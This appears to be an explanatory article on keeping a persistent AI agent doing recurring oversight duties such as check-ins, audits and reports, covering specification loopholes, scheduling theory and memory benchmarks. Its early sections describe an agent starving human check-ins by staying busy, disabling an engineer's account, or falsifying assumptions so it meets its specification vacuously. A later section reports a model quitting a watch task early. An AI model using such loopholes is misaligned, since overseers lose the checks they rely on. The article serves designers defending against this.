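If everything is in one implication and the engineer leaves for good, the left side is false and the agent may stop auditing its logs too, although the audit never needed the engineer. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system specified for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption fails, and the system satisfies its specification even if it stops serving planes altogether. For the server agent, it is better to require reports and audits unconditionally and give check-ins and renewals a separate condition each. However, the specification is then no longer a single GR(1) implication, so the fast method does not apply directly.

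### Satisfying the formula by breaking the assumption

A system may also be able to make the left side false itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win as long as no player gets injured, then injures a player in the last few minutes. In another example, the environment is assumed to keep sending requests, but never to repeat one before the system has granted it, and the system must grant each request. If the system grants nothing, the environment cannot send a second request without breaking this assumption, and it also breaks the assumption if it stops sending. The left side is therefore false, and the system satisfies its specification.

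The usual GR(1) algorithms apply a stricter reading, in which the system must keep its safety rules for as long as the environment keeps its own. This prevents the trick if each grant is due at the next step, because the system would break its rule before the environment had broken any. The trick still works if a grant is due only "eventually", as it does for other recurring duties without a time limit.

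An agent can most easily break the assumption by staying busy. Suppose the designer writes the assumption as GF check-in possible, where "possible" means that the engineer is online and the agent is free. Every morning at 8:30 the agent starts a two-hour update, and the engineer has gone by the time it finishes. A check-in is then never possible, so the assumption is false and the agent has broken no rule. Strong fairness has the same loophole if "enabled" requires the agent to be free. Van Glabbeek and Höfner acknowledge this in a footnote, where a strongly fair clerk never serves window 3 because its customers are there only while the clerk is busy elsewhere. This can happen without bad intent, and OpenClaw's option to hold a job until the whole agent is idle could have the same effect.

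The simplest fix is to write the assumption only about things outside the agent's control. If the condition is "engineer online", the agent has to pause the update or start it later. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) generalizes this by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption, so that the system cannot trivially falsify it. Designers can also look for the problem directly. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives a method for computing the positions from which a system can falsify its safety assumptions, which designers can compare with what they expected.

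For recurring promises, Bloem and colleagues describe a test, which they consider rather strong, that swaps the roles of system and environment. The environment passes if it could keep its assumptions whatever the system did. In the server example, an agent with administrator rights could disable the engineer's account, so "engineer online" fails the test. Yet the designer has good reason to rely on that assumption and only wants an agent that leaves the account alone.

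### Strategies that leave the environment room

Majumdar and colleagues restrict the system's strategy instead of the assumption. Their main example is a maze of three columns and two rows, where two robots can pass between the rows only through the middle column. The system controls one robot, which must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The environment controls the other, which is assumed to keep visiting the lower left and upper right. Both can succeed if they take turns in the middle. A standard synthesis tool instead produced a strategy in which, once the other robot has moved up, the system's robot drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can then no longer visit that corner, which violates the assumption, so the system's robot satisfies its specification without reaching its own corners again.

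The repair adds a requirement called non-conflictingness. After every finite run that the strategy permits, the environment must still be able to satisfy all the recurring conditions assumed of it. Parking in the corner fails this requirement. The standard algorithm ranks states by how the system can win from them, but it can give the same rank to a state from which the system can force its own goal and one from which it can only block the environment's goal. The new algorithm separates the two by adding a fourth nested loop to the usual three, and its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

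Majumdar and colleagues tested both algorithms on five mazes in which blocking was possible, and the standard one returned a blocking strategy every time. In the maze with 20 rows, it took 21 seconds and produced a strategy with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced one with 5,799. The blocking strategy is small because parking a robot takes little planning. When they let the other robot jump over the first, blocking no longer worked, and the differences in time and size shrank. The standard algorithm then took 37 seconds and produced a strategy with 3,926 states, while the new one took 163 seconds and produced one with 6,000.

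A designer could use this method for the scheduler that decides which duty the model works on next, though not for the model itself. It would rule out a scheduler that fills the engineer's hour with updates every day. Finding such a fault in an existing agent is harder, because non-conflictingness is a property of the whole strategy rather than of any single run. A log with no check-ins for a year doesn't show whether the engineer could ever have got through. To find out, an auditor would need the scheduler's code, or tests in which a simulated engineer comes online at many different times.

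The requirement also depends on the environment being able to use any opening the system leaves. Majumdar and colleagues note that if the other robot had to return to the lower left to recharge before going to the upper right, their non-blocking strategy could still obstruct it. Similarly, a scheduler that left the agent free only at 3 a.m. would meet the requirement if the model of the environment allowed the engineer to log on at any hour. The designer therefore has to put the engineer's real working hours into the model.

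## Fitting several duties into one agent's time

A fairness requirement describes which schedules are acceptable, but not how to find one or whether one exists. The server agent does one thing per step, so each report or audit takes up a step it could have used for repairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that every job takes one step, is possible at any time and always succeeds.

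### How priorities starve a duty

The simplest method is to rank the jobs and always do the highest-ranked one that is waiting. Won, in *Scheduling*, gives this as the first rule for an operating system's priority queues. Jobs of equal rank take turns.

Suppose the server agent ranks repairs first, then reports, check-ins, renewals and audits. If a broken service is always waiting, the agent does only repairs and the other jobs starve. Jobs can also starve when repairs leave some steps free. If repairs take nine steps out of every ten and a report falls due every four steps, a report is always waiting when the free step comes. The agent spends that step on the report, so it never checks in, renews or audits. A job starves whenever the jobs ranked above it can together fill every step.

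Ranking repairs last is safe for this agent. In every 24 steps, the four duties take up 15: 6 reports, 4 check-ins, 3 renewals and 2 audits. That leaves 9 steps for repairs, though an urgent repair may have to wait a few steps.

By default, OpenClaw gives the agent's foreground work priority, so its "Proactive check" waits until the agent is idle. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, in October 2026 a heartbeat turn waited whenever its session had work running or queued. That suits a personal assistant, whose user shouldn't have to wait for a weather check to finish. It works poorly for a log audit on a busy agent, and OpenClaw advises owners to leave the idle-only option off in such cases.

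Ranks can also change while jobs run. Arpaci-Dusseau's *Scheduling* describes a scheduler in which a new job starts at the highest priority and drops a level each time it uses up its allotment of time there. This favours short jobs, but a long one can sink to the bottom and stay there while new short ones keep arriving. A long log audit could get stuck this way behind a stream of small repairs.

### Taking turns, ageing and deadlines

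In round-robin scheduling, the agent ignores rank and works through a fixed list, doing one job per step and then starting again at the top. With n jobs, each gets a turn every n steps, so none is put off indefinitely. But the gap is the same for every job. If the server agent rotates through its four duties plus repairs, it does each one every 5 steps, which is longer than the report's limit of 4.

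Ageing keeps the ranks but raises a job's score while it waits. Suppose repairs always score 10, while the audit's score resets to 0 after each run and then rises by one point per step. Eleven steps after its last run, the audit scores 11 and runs ahead of repairs. No job can starve as long as the fixed scores have a ceiling and every waiting job keeps gaining points. How long a job waits depends on how fast it gains them. A report that also gained one point per step would wait 11 steps. At three points per step, it would overtake repairs on the fourth step, in time for its limit, unless another duty scored higher.

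Earliest-deadline-first uses the time limits directly. In the standard version, each duty has a series of back-to-back windows and one instance falls due in each. The report's windows are steps 1–4, 5–8 and so on, and the check-in's are 1–6, 7–12 and so on. At each step, the agent looks at the instances whose window has opened and does the one whose window closes soonest. If none is waiting, it does repairs. When the duties need no more steps in total than the agent has, this rule meets every deadline. For the server agent it produces a pattern that repeats every 24 steps:

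| Duty | Steps on which the agent does it | Longest gap | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Human check-in | 2, 7, 14, 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Permission renewal | 3, 10, 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Log audit | 4, 15 | 13 | 12 |

Each duty is done once in every one of its windows, yet three of the four exceed their maximum gap, because an agent can do a duty early in one window and later in the next. Requiring a duty once in every six-step window is therefore a weaker rule than requiring that it never be done more than six steps apart.

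One could instead count each deadline from the last time the agent did the job, so that a check-in at step 7 makes the next one due by step 13. These deadlines match the intended rule, but always choosing the job with the nearest deadline is no longer always enough to meet them. For example, if repairs have a limit of 5 steps, all five clocks start at step 0, and ties go to the job that has waited longest, the agent meets every limit until step 23. A check-in, a repair and a report are then all due by step 25, with two steps left for three jobs, and the report is late. The timetables below show that all the limits can be met together. The agent missed one because it considered only the nearest deadline at each step, not how later deadlines would pile up.

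### Remembering whose turn it is

To follow a round-robin, an agent must know which job comes next, and its surroundings may not reveal this. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) illustrates the problem with a controller that keeps returning to a junction where one branch leads to a and the other to b. Its objective is to see both letters infinitely often. A memoryless strategy chooses based only on the current position, so the controller takes the same branch on every visit and never sees the other letter. One bit of memory fixes this by letting the controller record which letter it saw last and go to the other.

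For n duties, the bit becomes a counter that runs from 1 to n and then returns to 1. When the counter is at 3, the agent does the third duty and only then moves the counter to 4. If the agent always completes the current duty eventually, the counter keeps cycling and the agent performs every duty infinitely often. Reward functions for training can use the same counter.

A language model that starts a fresh session with the same prompt and the same healthy servers as the day before resembles the controller at the junction. It may choose a status report as the most useful task every morning, with good reasons each time, and never do the audit.

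Randomness can replace the memory. Randour notes that if a memoryless controller gives both branches some chance, both letters will occur infinitely often with probability 1. However, the gaps between occurrences then have no limit, as with the coin-tossing scheduler. If the server agent picked one of its five jobs at random at each step, any given stretch of 4 steps would have about a 41% chance of containing no report. A counter for four duties takes only two bits, so leaving it out saves little.

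With a strict counter, one blocked duty can hold up all the others. If the counter is at "check-in" and the engineer is away for a month, the agent doesn't get to its other duties during that time. The queue described in the last section avoids this because the agent skips blocked duties and leaves them at the front.

### OpenClaw's rotating checks

OpenClaw includes this kind of rotation in the standing instructions it gives each new agent. The July 2026 version of its *AGENTS.md template* lists four things to check: urgent email, calendar events in the next day or two, social media mentions, and the weather if the user might go out. The agent is to rotate through them two to four times a day and record when it last checked each one in a file, with heartbeat-state.json as the suggested name. In the sample file, email and calendar have timestamps, and weather has an empty entry, meaning the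 agent hasn't checked it yet.

Timestamps let the agent work out how overdue each check is, which ageing and deadline rules require, whereas a counter only shows which check is next. In the current version, OpenClaw keeps the rotation but moves the timing into each automation's "scratch", a short private note that the software loads whenever that job runs, and instructs the agent not to create a separate file. The agent no longer has to remember to open the record, which removes one way of losing it. In both versions, the model still has to write down the time and choose the next check correctly.

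The same template contains a priority rule that could keep one duty from being carried out. The agent should contact its user if it hasn't said anything for more than eight hours, but should stay quiet if the user is clearly busy. When both conditions apply, staying quiet takes priority, so a user who always looks busy to the agent might never hear from it about anything that isn't urgent. That may be what the user of a personal assistant wants, but an owner who relies on check-ins for oversight would need a limit on how long the agent can postpone them.

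### Pinwheel scheduling

Pinwheel scheduling is the problem of deciding whether a set of gap limits fits into one agent's time. *Towards the 5/6-Density Conjecture of Pinwheel Scheduling* (Gasieniec, Smith and Wild, 2021) recounts that Holte and colleagues introduced it in 1989 for a ground station that has to listen to several satellites in turn. Each task i, from 1 to n, has a period aᵢ. A valid schedule does one task per step, forever, so that every stretch of aᵢ consecutive steps contains task i at least once. This is bounded recurrence for several duties at once, with aᵢ as the limit on the gap.

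Task i needs at least one step in every aᵢ, so it takes up at least 1/aᵢ of the agent's time. The sum of these shares is the density:

D = 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ

If the density D is more than 1, no schedule exists. A D of 1 or less doesn't guarantee one, because two tasks may need the same step.

Any set with density up to 1/2 has an easy solution. Round each period down to a power of two, which less than doubles the density and so keeps it below 1. Periods that are powers of two fit together neatly, since each longer period is a multiple of every shorter one. The method often works above 1/2 as well. The server agent's periods of 4, 6, 8 and 12 round down to 4, 4, 8 and 8, with density 0.75, and give an eight-step cycle:

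report, check-in, renewal, repairs, report, check-in, audit, repairs

Between 1989 and 2002, mathematicians raised the density up to which a schedule is guaranteed to exist from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 0.7 and then to 3/4. Kawamura (2026), in *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling*, proved that every set of whole-number periods with density up to 5/6 has a schedule, as Chan and Chin had conjectured in 1993.

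Kawamura's proof uses two facts. A schedule remains valid if a task's period gets longer, and an agent that can do one task every a steps can instead alternate between two tasks, doing each every 2a steps. Kawamura applies these facts in reverse to merge the tasks with the longest periods, two at a time, until no long periods remain. With some rounding, every case reduces to one of 25,592,972 sets with periods of at most 21. A schedule for one set often works for others with longer periods, so only 676,225 sets needed checking, and a computer search confirmed that all of them have schedules.

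### Why the guarantee stops at 5/6

No schedule can satisfy three tasks with periods 2, 3 and M, however large M is. Suppose the agent does task 3 at some step t after the first step. Every two consecutive steps must include task 1, so the agent must do task 1 at steps t − 1 and t + 1. Steps t − 1, t and t + 1 then don't include task 2, which the agent must do at least once in every three consecutive steps.

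The density here is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/M, or 5/6 + 1/M. When M is a million, the density is barely above 5/6, but the agent still can't fit in one extra step every million steps. So no density limit above 5/6 can guarantee a schedule in every case.

Some sets of tasks can be scheduled at densities above the guaranteed level. For example, periods 2, 4 and 4 have density 1, and repeating tasks 1, 2, 1, 3 in that order satisfies them. The guarantee also improves when no task is very frequent. *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound* (Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that a density of 0.85 suffices if the shortest period is at least 4, as it is for the server agent. This bound is the best possible, because periods 4, 5, 5 and 5 have a density of exactly 0.85 and leave no room for a fifth task, however rare.

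In general, deciding whether a set with density between 5/6 and 1 has a schedule is very hard. Fotakis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pinwheel Scheduling is PSPACE-Complete* that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. This matters little for an agent with a handful of duties. A program can describe each situation by how many steps have passed since each task was last done, and for periods 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 there are only 4 × 5 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 11,520 situations. An agent that can keep meeting its duties forever must eventually repeat a situation, so the program only has to look for a loop. Gasieniec and colleagues published a list of 23 schedules that covers every solvable set of up to five tasks.

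### The server agent's timetable

The four duties have density 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/12 = 15/24, or 0.625. That is below 5/6, so they fit. Whether the agent can do its main work as well depends on how regularly that work has to happen:

| Repairs needed at least every | Total density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.825 | Possible, by Kawamura's theorem |
| 4 steps | 0.875 | Possible, by the eight-step cycle above |
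| 3 steps | 0.958 | Impossible, since no schedule listed by Gasieniec and colleagues fits |
| 2 steps | 1.125 | Impossible, since the density exceeds 1 |

If the agent must do repairs every second step, it has 12 repairs and 15 duties to complete in 24 steps. That makes 27 jobs, so no scheduling rule or better model can fit them all in. Repairs every third step would need only 23 of the 24 steps, but that also fails because the jobs conflict with each other.

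The table concerns the longest wait between repairs, which is different from the total time spent on them. The eight-step cycle gives repairs a quarter of the steps. A cycle of twelve gives them a third, with the same longest gap of 4:

report, check-in, repairs, renewal, report, audit, repairs, check-in, report, renewal, repairs, repairs

Repairs can get at most 9 of every 24 steps, or 37.5%, if the agent does every duty exactly at its limit. It can do this by starting the report at step 1, the check-in at step 2, the renewal at step 3 and the audit at step 4, and repeating them every 4, 6, 8 and 12 steps respectively. The agent then has a duty at every step from 25 to 29, so it can't do any repairs between step 24 and step 30.

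With repairs every 5 steps, the density is 1/120 below 5/6 and 1/40 below 0.85. The owner could therefore add a duty with a limit of 40 steps, and Fujiwara and colleagues' result would guarantee that everything still fits. Kawamura's theorem alone would guarantee room only for a duty with a limit of 120 steps or more. Duties are easy to add to an agent's instructions one at a time, and calculating the density is a quick way to notice when the list has become too long.

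An owner whose list is too long can drop a duty, run the audit on a second agent, or relax the limits. Lengthening every limit by half turns the impossible set 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 into 3, 6, 9, 12 and 18, which has a density of 0.75. Kawamura also studies how to find the smallest such relaxation, using the example of a bamboo garden. Each plant grows at its own daily rate, and the gardener cuts one plant to the ground each day to keep the tallest plant as short as possible. Kawamura's method estimates the lowest achievable height to within a factor of 4/3.

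### What the model leaves out

Real jobs vary in length. A server update that takes four steps and can't stop halfway leaves at least 5 steps between the reports on either side of it, so it makes a report late even if the update happens only once a month. This conflict doesn't show up in the density. A long job causes less trouble if the agent can split it up. An audit split into three one-step parts counts as three tasks, each with a period of 12, which raises the density of the four duties from 0.625 to about 0.79. Adding repairs every 5 steps would raise it to 0.99, which is too high for any of the general guarantees to apply.

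A timetable that marks a duty as done when its session starts will also count attempts that fail. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on a social network for AI agents, waking each about every 20 minutes for a week. When the agents hit the network's rate limits, their sessions kept starting on schedule but produced no visible output, and the researchers sometimes had to step in. They could count about 400 sessions per agent but couldn't tell exactly how many had achieved anything.

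Scheduling every duty twice as often, so that a single failure never matters, would double the server agent's density to 1.25, which is impossible. Doubling only the check-ins is feasible, with a density of about 0.79. The agent can also retry only after a failure, if it notices the failure at once and the timetable has slack. In the twelve-step cycle, check-ins are 6 steps apart, so any failed check-in breaks the limit. In the eight-step cycle, they are 4 steps apart, so the agent can retry at the next repair step and still meet the limit, though this delays the servers' repair.

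The pinwheel model also has only one worker, but a check-in takes the engineer's time as well as the agent's. If each answer takes the engineer one step, six agents that each check in every 6 steps take all of the engineer's time, and a seventh can't fit even if every agent has time to spare.

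## Remembering a duty and acting on time: what controlled tests show

A timetable only works if the agent does each job when it is due. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment. An intention can be time-based, such as taking a tablet at 9pm, or event-based, such as passing on a message when a colleague next walks in. The server agent's log audit is time-based. Its check-in is partly event-based, because the agent has to notice that the engineer has come online.

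Retrospective memory, by contrast, means recalling a fact when asked. Someone who forgets to post a letter while driving past the postbox could still explain what the letter is for if asked. An agent could similarly list all four of its duties on request and still fail to perform them. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, cite research linking a substantial share of major airline accidents to cockpit actions that crews put off and then forgot.

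### One simulated week

PM-Bench adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in people. It covers seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, picks one of three ordinary activities to advance the day, and decides which tasks, if any, to carry out from a menu. The menu mixes tasks that are due, tasks that aren't due yet, and decoys. In one breakfast scene, the agent should take an antibiotic and leave the other entries alone, including an intake form it must finish later.

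The week has 83 tasks, 57 event-based and 26 time-based, of which 81 count towards the score. Repeated routines such as taking medication make up 28 of the tasks, and the other 55 are one-offs. Seven tasks are due on a later day than the agent hears about them, and 11 updates cancel, change or reschedule a task. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other information channels unless it asks. Fifteen tasks depend on a channel other than the clock, so an agent that never checks those channels can't know that these tasks are due.

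Liu and Gabriel score each run with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tasks the agent carried out at the right step, FP is the number it carried out when they weren't due (false alarms), and FN is the number of due tasks it didn't carry out at the right step (misses). An agent that picks nearly everything on the menu scores badly because of false alarms, and one that acts only when it is certain scores badly because of misses.

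They tested eight models, from the small open model Qwen3-8B to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in eight set-ups. Two of the set-ups only recombined the proposals from the helper-agent runs by voting, and they had the lowest average scores. These are the other six:

| Set-up | Average F1 | Due tasks done on time, out of 648 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 358 | 199 |
| Model with a written to-do list | 62.8% | 358 | 134 |
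| Heartbeat that the agent can switch on or off | 65.1% | 398 | 178 |
| Forced heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 378 | 422 |
| Forced heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 394 | 489 |
| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 274 | 273 |

The counts cover all eight models, and the number of tasks done on time follows from the pooled F1 scores. The 65.1% in the paper's abstract is the average over all eight models in the best set-up, although the wording suggests it is GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest of any model in the study.

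The optional heartbeat's lead comes largely from one model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% alone to 71.9% with the heartbeat. Three of the other seven models did slightly worse with it than without it. If Qwen3-8B is excluded, the to-do list leads by 65.0% to 64.1%. Each model ran only once in each set-up, always on the same week, so it remains unclear which of the two aids is better.

### Missed duties and false alarms

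A heartbeat in PM-Bench suggests channels for the agent to check but doesn't show what is due. A forced heartbeat every 30 minutes made the models check more often. They caught 60.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock, up from 46.4% without a heartbeat, and 19 of the 120 tasks that depended on other channels, up from 4. But false alarms rose from 199 to 489, which lowered F1 overall.

More monitoring didn't always help either. The helper agents and their coordinator made 1,661 queries, compared with 106 for the models working alone, yet they caught only 6 of the 120 tasks that depended on other channels. They also missed more than half of the tasks whose cue was in the scene. Liu and Gabriel conclude that an agent also has to know when to stop monitoring and how to turn what it finds into a decision.

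F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, but an owner might not. Compared with the models alone, the 30-minute heartbeat prevented 36 misses and caused 290 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. It might be for a log audit, where an unnecessary run takes one step and a missed one could leave an intrusion undiscovered. For check-ins, that many false alarms would take up a lot of the engineer's time.

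Scheduled jobs avoid much of this trade-off for time-based duties, because the model doesn't have to judge when those duties are due. Event-based duties still require someone or something to decide whether the event has happened.

PM-Bench is also easier than real deployment in one important way, because its menu lists the agent's open tasks at every step. The agent has to recognise the right moment to act but doesn't have to remember the duty unaided, whereas a server agent that has forgotten its log audit has no such menu to remind it.

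### Intentions that nobody stated

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed both the menu and the instruction. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello, although they never asked for a reminder. The benchmark's 1,265 tasks cover everyday situations and software work, such as a programmer temporarily switching off a security check.

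Most scenarios come in several versions. In the "clean" version, the user's last message contains only the trigger. In the "overloaded" version, the same message also asks for something else. A third version tests for false alarms by resolving the problem earlier in the conversation, so the model should say nothing about it. The table shows how often each model responded correctly:

| Model | Reminder needed, clean | Reminder needed, overloaded | No reminder needed |
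|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning almost never missed a needed reminder, but it gave an unnecessary one more than half the time. Without the third version of the test, the model would have looked nearly perfect. More reasoning greatly reduced how much a competing request hurt performance, but it had almost no effect on unnecessary reminders.

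Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost the information or just failed to use it. They added a direct question to the same conversations, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, even when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It gave the reminder unprompted in over 90% of the shortest conversations but in under 40% of the longest. An owner who asks an agent to list its duties would therefore learn little about whether it will perform them.

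In scenarios about keeping track of objects and settings, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57.4% to 100% when the user added a general request to be told if they had forgotten something. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. Standing duties are usually explicit instructions, so the higher figures are a better guide to how well a model will remember them. But even with an explicit request, the model failed about one time in five in long conversations, and more often when the last message also asked for something else.

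Searching past conversations for relevant text lowered GPT-4.1's overall accuracy to 51.6%, from 60.0% when it read the whole conversation. "I've arrived" shares no words with a remark about a cello, so a search for similar text is unlikely to find that remark. A memory system that kept important facts permanently in the prompt reached 62.3%, slightly better than reading the full conversation. This supports putting standing duties in a file that the software loads on every run.

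Reminders were also missed more often after harder intervening work. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen3 model solve a competition mathematics problem between the user's remark and the trigger. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the problems that took the least reasoning and about 40% after those that took the most. When it had spent between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens on a problem, it gave the reminder 47.1% of the time after solving it and 37.8% after getting it wrong. If other agents behave similarly, the server agent is most likely to forget a status report just after struggling with a difficult repair, when the operations team has the most reason to want one.

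*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to longer stretches of daily life. Each of its 1,000 timelines contains 200 events, described as a wearable device might record them. An average of 114.5 events separate the forming of an intention from the moment to act on it. For example, a user might run out of oat milk and pass a grocery shop days later. The paper's agent stores each event with descriptions of future situations and times in which it could matter, then compares those descriptions with what is happening now. It scored 9.7 F1 points higher than the strongest alternative.

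### Recording whether a duty recurs

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that keeps a list of pending intentions. Each entry contains the goal, any condition for acting, the observations that support it, and a label for whether it happens once or recurs. At each step, the model decides whether to act, wait or look up a missing fact. It also checks whether someone has already met or withdrawn the goal. A one-off intention leaves the list once the agent has acted on it, while a recurring one stays.

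On PM-Bench, the new method increased on-time completions and reduced false alarms. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 57 of the 81 tasks on time, up from 35 with no added memory, and its false alarms fell from 18 to 8. Across five models, average F1 rose from 47.9% to 73.2%. The best of the six rival memory systems, which uses a second agent to watch the first and remind it, averaged 69.5% and did slightly better than the new method on one model.

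Part of the lead came from feedback that the rival systems didn't receive. The main PM-Bench results for the two Claude models reflect lessons drawn from the scorer's feedback after each simulated day. Bei and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with and without this feedback. The average lead over the strongest rival was 3.9 points with it and 1.9 points without it.

Further experiments tested the method with parts of it switched off. Deleting all pending intentions whenever a new event arrived lowered F1 by only about two points. That is a surprisingly small drop for a test of memory, probably because PM-Bench's menu keeps showing the agent what it might have to do. Leaving completed one-off tasks on the list led to more false alarms, because the agent acted on them again. The opposite mistake would be worse for a standing duty, because an agent that labelled "audit the logs"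 as a one-off would drop the duty for good after the first audit. The experiments don't show how often models choose the wrong label.

### Noticing that time has passed

A time-based duty also requires the agent to know how long it has been since it last performed the duty. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents account for elapsed time. In their test conversations, an agent had already looked something up or taken an action, and the user asked a related question after a gap of varying length. A share price, for example, needs checking again after a few minutes, while a published regulation probably doesn't. Human annotators judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

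Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on cases where people thought using a tool was necessary and cases where they thought it unnecessary, so guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models use tools more often in both kinds of case. Models also used tools more as conversations got longer, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a measure of elapsed time. That would mislead a persistent agent, because its consecutive messages may be seconds or hours apart.

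A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples in the prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Further training on similar cases produced large gains in the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried, so training can at least partly correct the weakness. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

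Models have also been poor at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them. Without access to a clock, GPT-5 typically gave estimates about six times too long, and GPT-4o nearly four times. In a separate test with tools, GPT-4o guessed afterwards that it had spent 30 seconds on jobs that had taken ten minutes.

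The more recent *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each in its maker's own coding software, on 222 tasks ranging from exam questions to research projects. The agents could check the time. For each task, they received three separate requests, each to work for a different period. The longest period was usually 16 times the shortest.

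| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times too long or short | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to spend. The difference between Fable and Astra came mainly from the models, since it persisted when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's. Access to a clock alone didn't keep Fable on time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the time, then started pacing itself and answered after a quarter of an hour.

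Agents that finished on time also didn't always work throughout. In 11 of 49 punctual runs by Astra on practical tasks, the agent was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and gone to sleep until the time was up. An agent told to spend ten minutes on every log audit could therefore take the full ten minutes but spend only two of them auditing.

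All three agents tended to overestimate how long a task would take when they had no time limit, with estimates typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. A scheduler reserving time for an audit would do better to use the durations of previous audits than the model's estimate.

Estimates made afterwards were far better, as long as the agent could see time cues in its transcript. Sol's typical error was 7% in a replay of the full transcript. When the researchers removed timestamps and similar cues, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions, and the comparison covered only 23 tasks. Still, it suggests that these agents work out elapsed time from the text of the transcript. Compaction could remove the time cues, which is another reason to keep each duty's last-run time in a file.

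### Waiting without giving up

Much of a standing duty is waiting until there is something to do. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a share-trading site and a calendar. One task asks the agent to watch a jobs page and apply if a new role mentions a particular software tool. Each simulation normally lasts ten minutes. In 20 tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

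The study compared two waiting tools. One put the agent to sleep for a number of seconds that the agent chose. The other, wait_for, took a description of the awaited event and checked the page once a second. It called the language model only when the page had changed, to check whether the change matched the description.

| GPT-5.4's results | Sleep | wait_for |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
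| Success when the event never happens | 70% | 95% |
| Median cost per task, up to 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task, up to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |

With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped watching for the event while acknowledging that it hadn't happened. It reported, in effect, that it had checked and found nothing, as if it only had to check once. Most of its failures in the longer simulations came from giving up early. Agents with the sleep tool also tended to sleep for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so they checked repeatedly during each wait, which cost money and lengthened the transcript.

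GPT-5.4 did worse with the better tool, wait_for, on tasks that required it to act during the wait, such as opening each conversation to look for an attachment. It succeeded 50% of the time with wait_for and 60% with sleep, probably because wait_for watches only the open page. The two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, succeeded about equally often with either tool, though wait_for roughly halved the cost.

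In the longer simulations, GPT-5.4 took a median of 55 seconds to react with wait_for and 39 seconds with sleep. That difference hardly matters for a duty due every few hours. More importantly, wait_for leaves the waiting to ordinary code, so the model has fewer chances to end the job early.

### Duties that repeat for months

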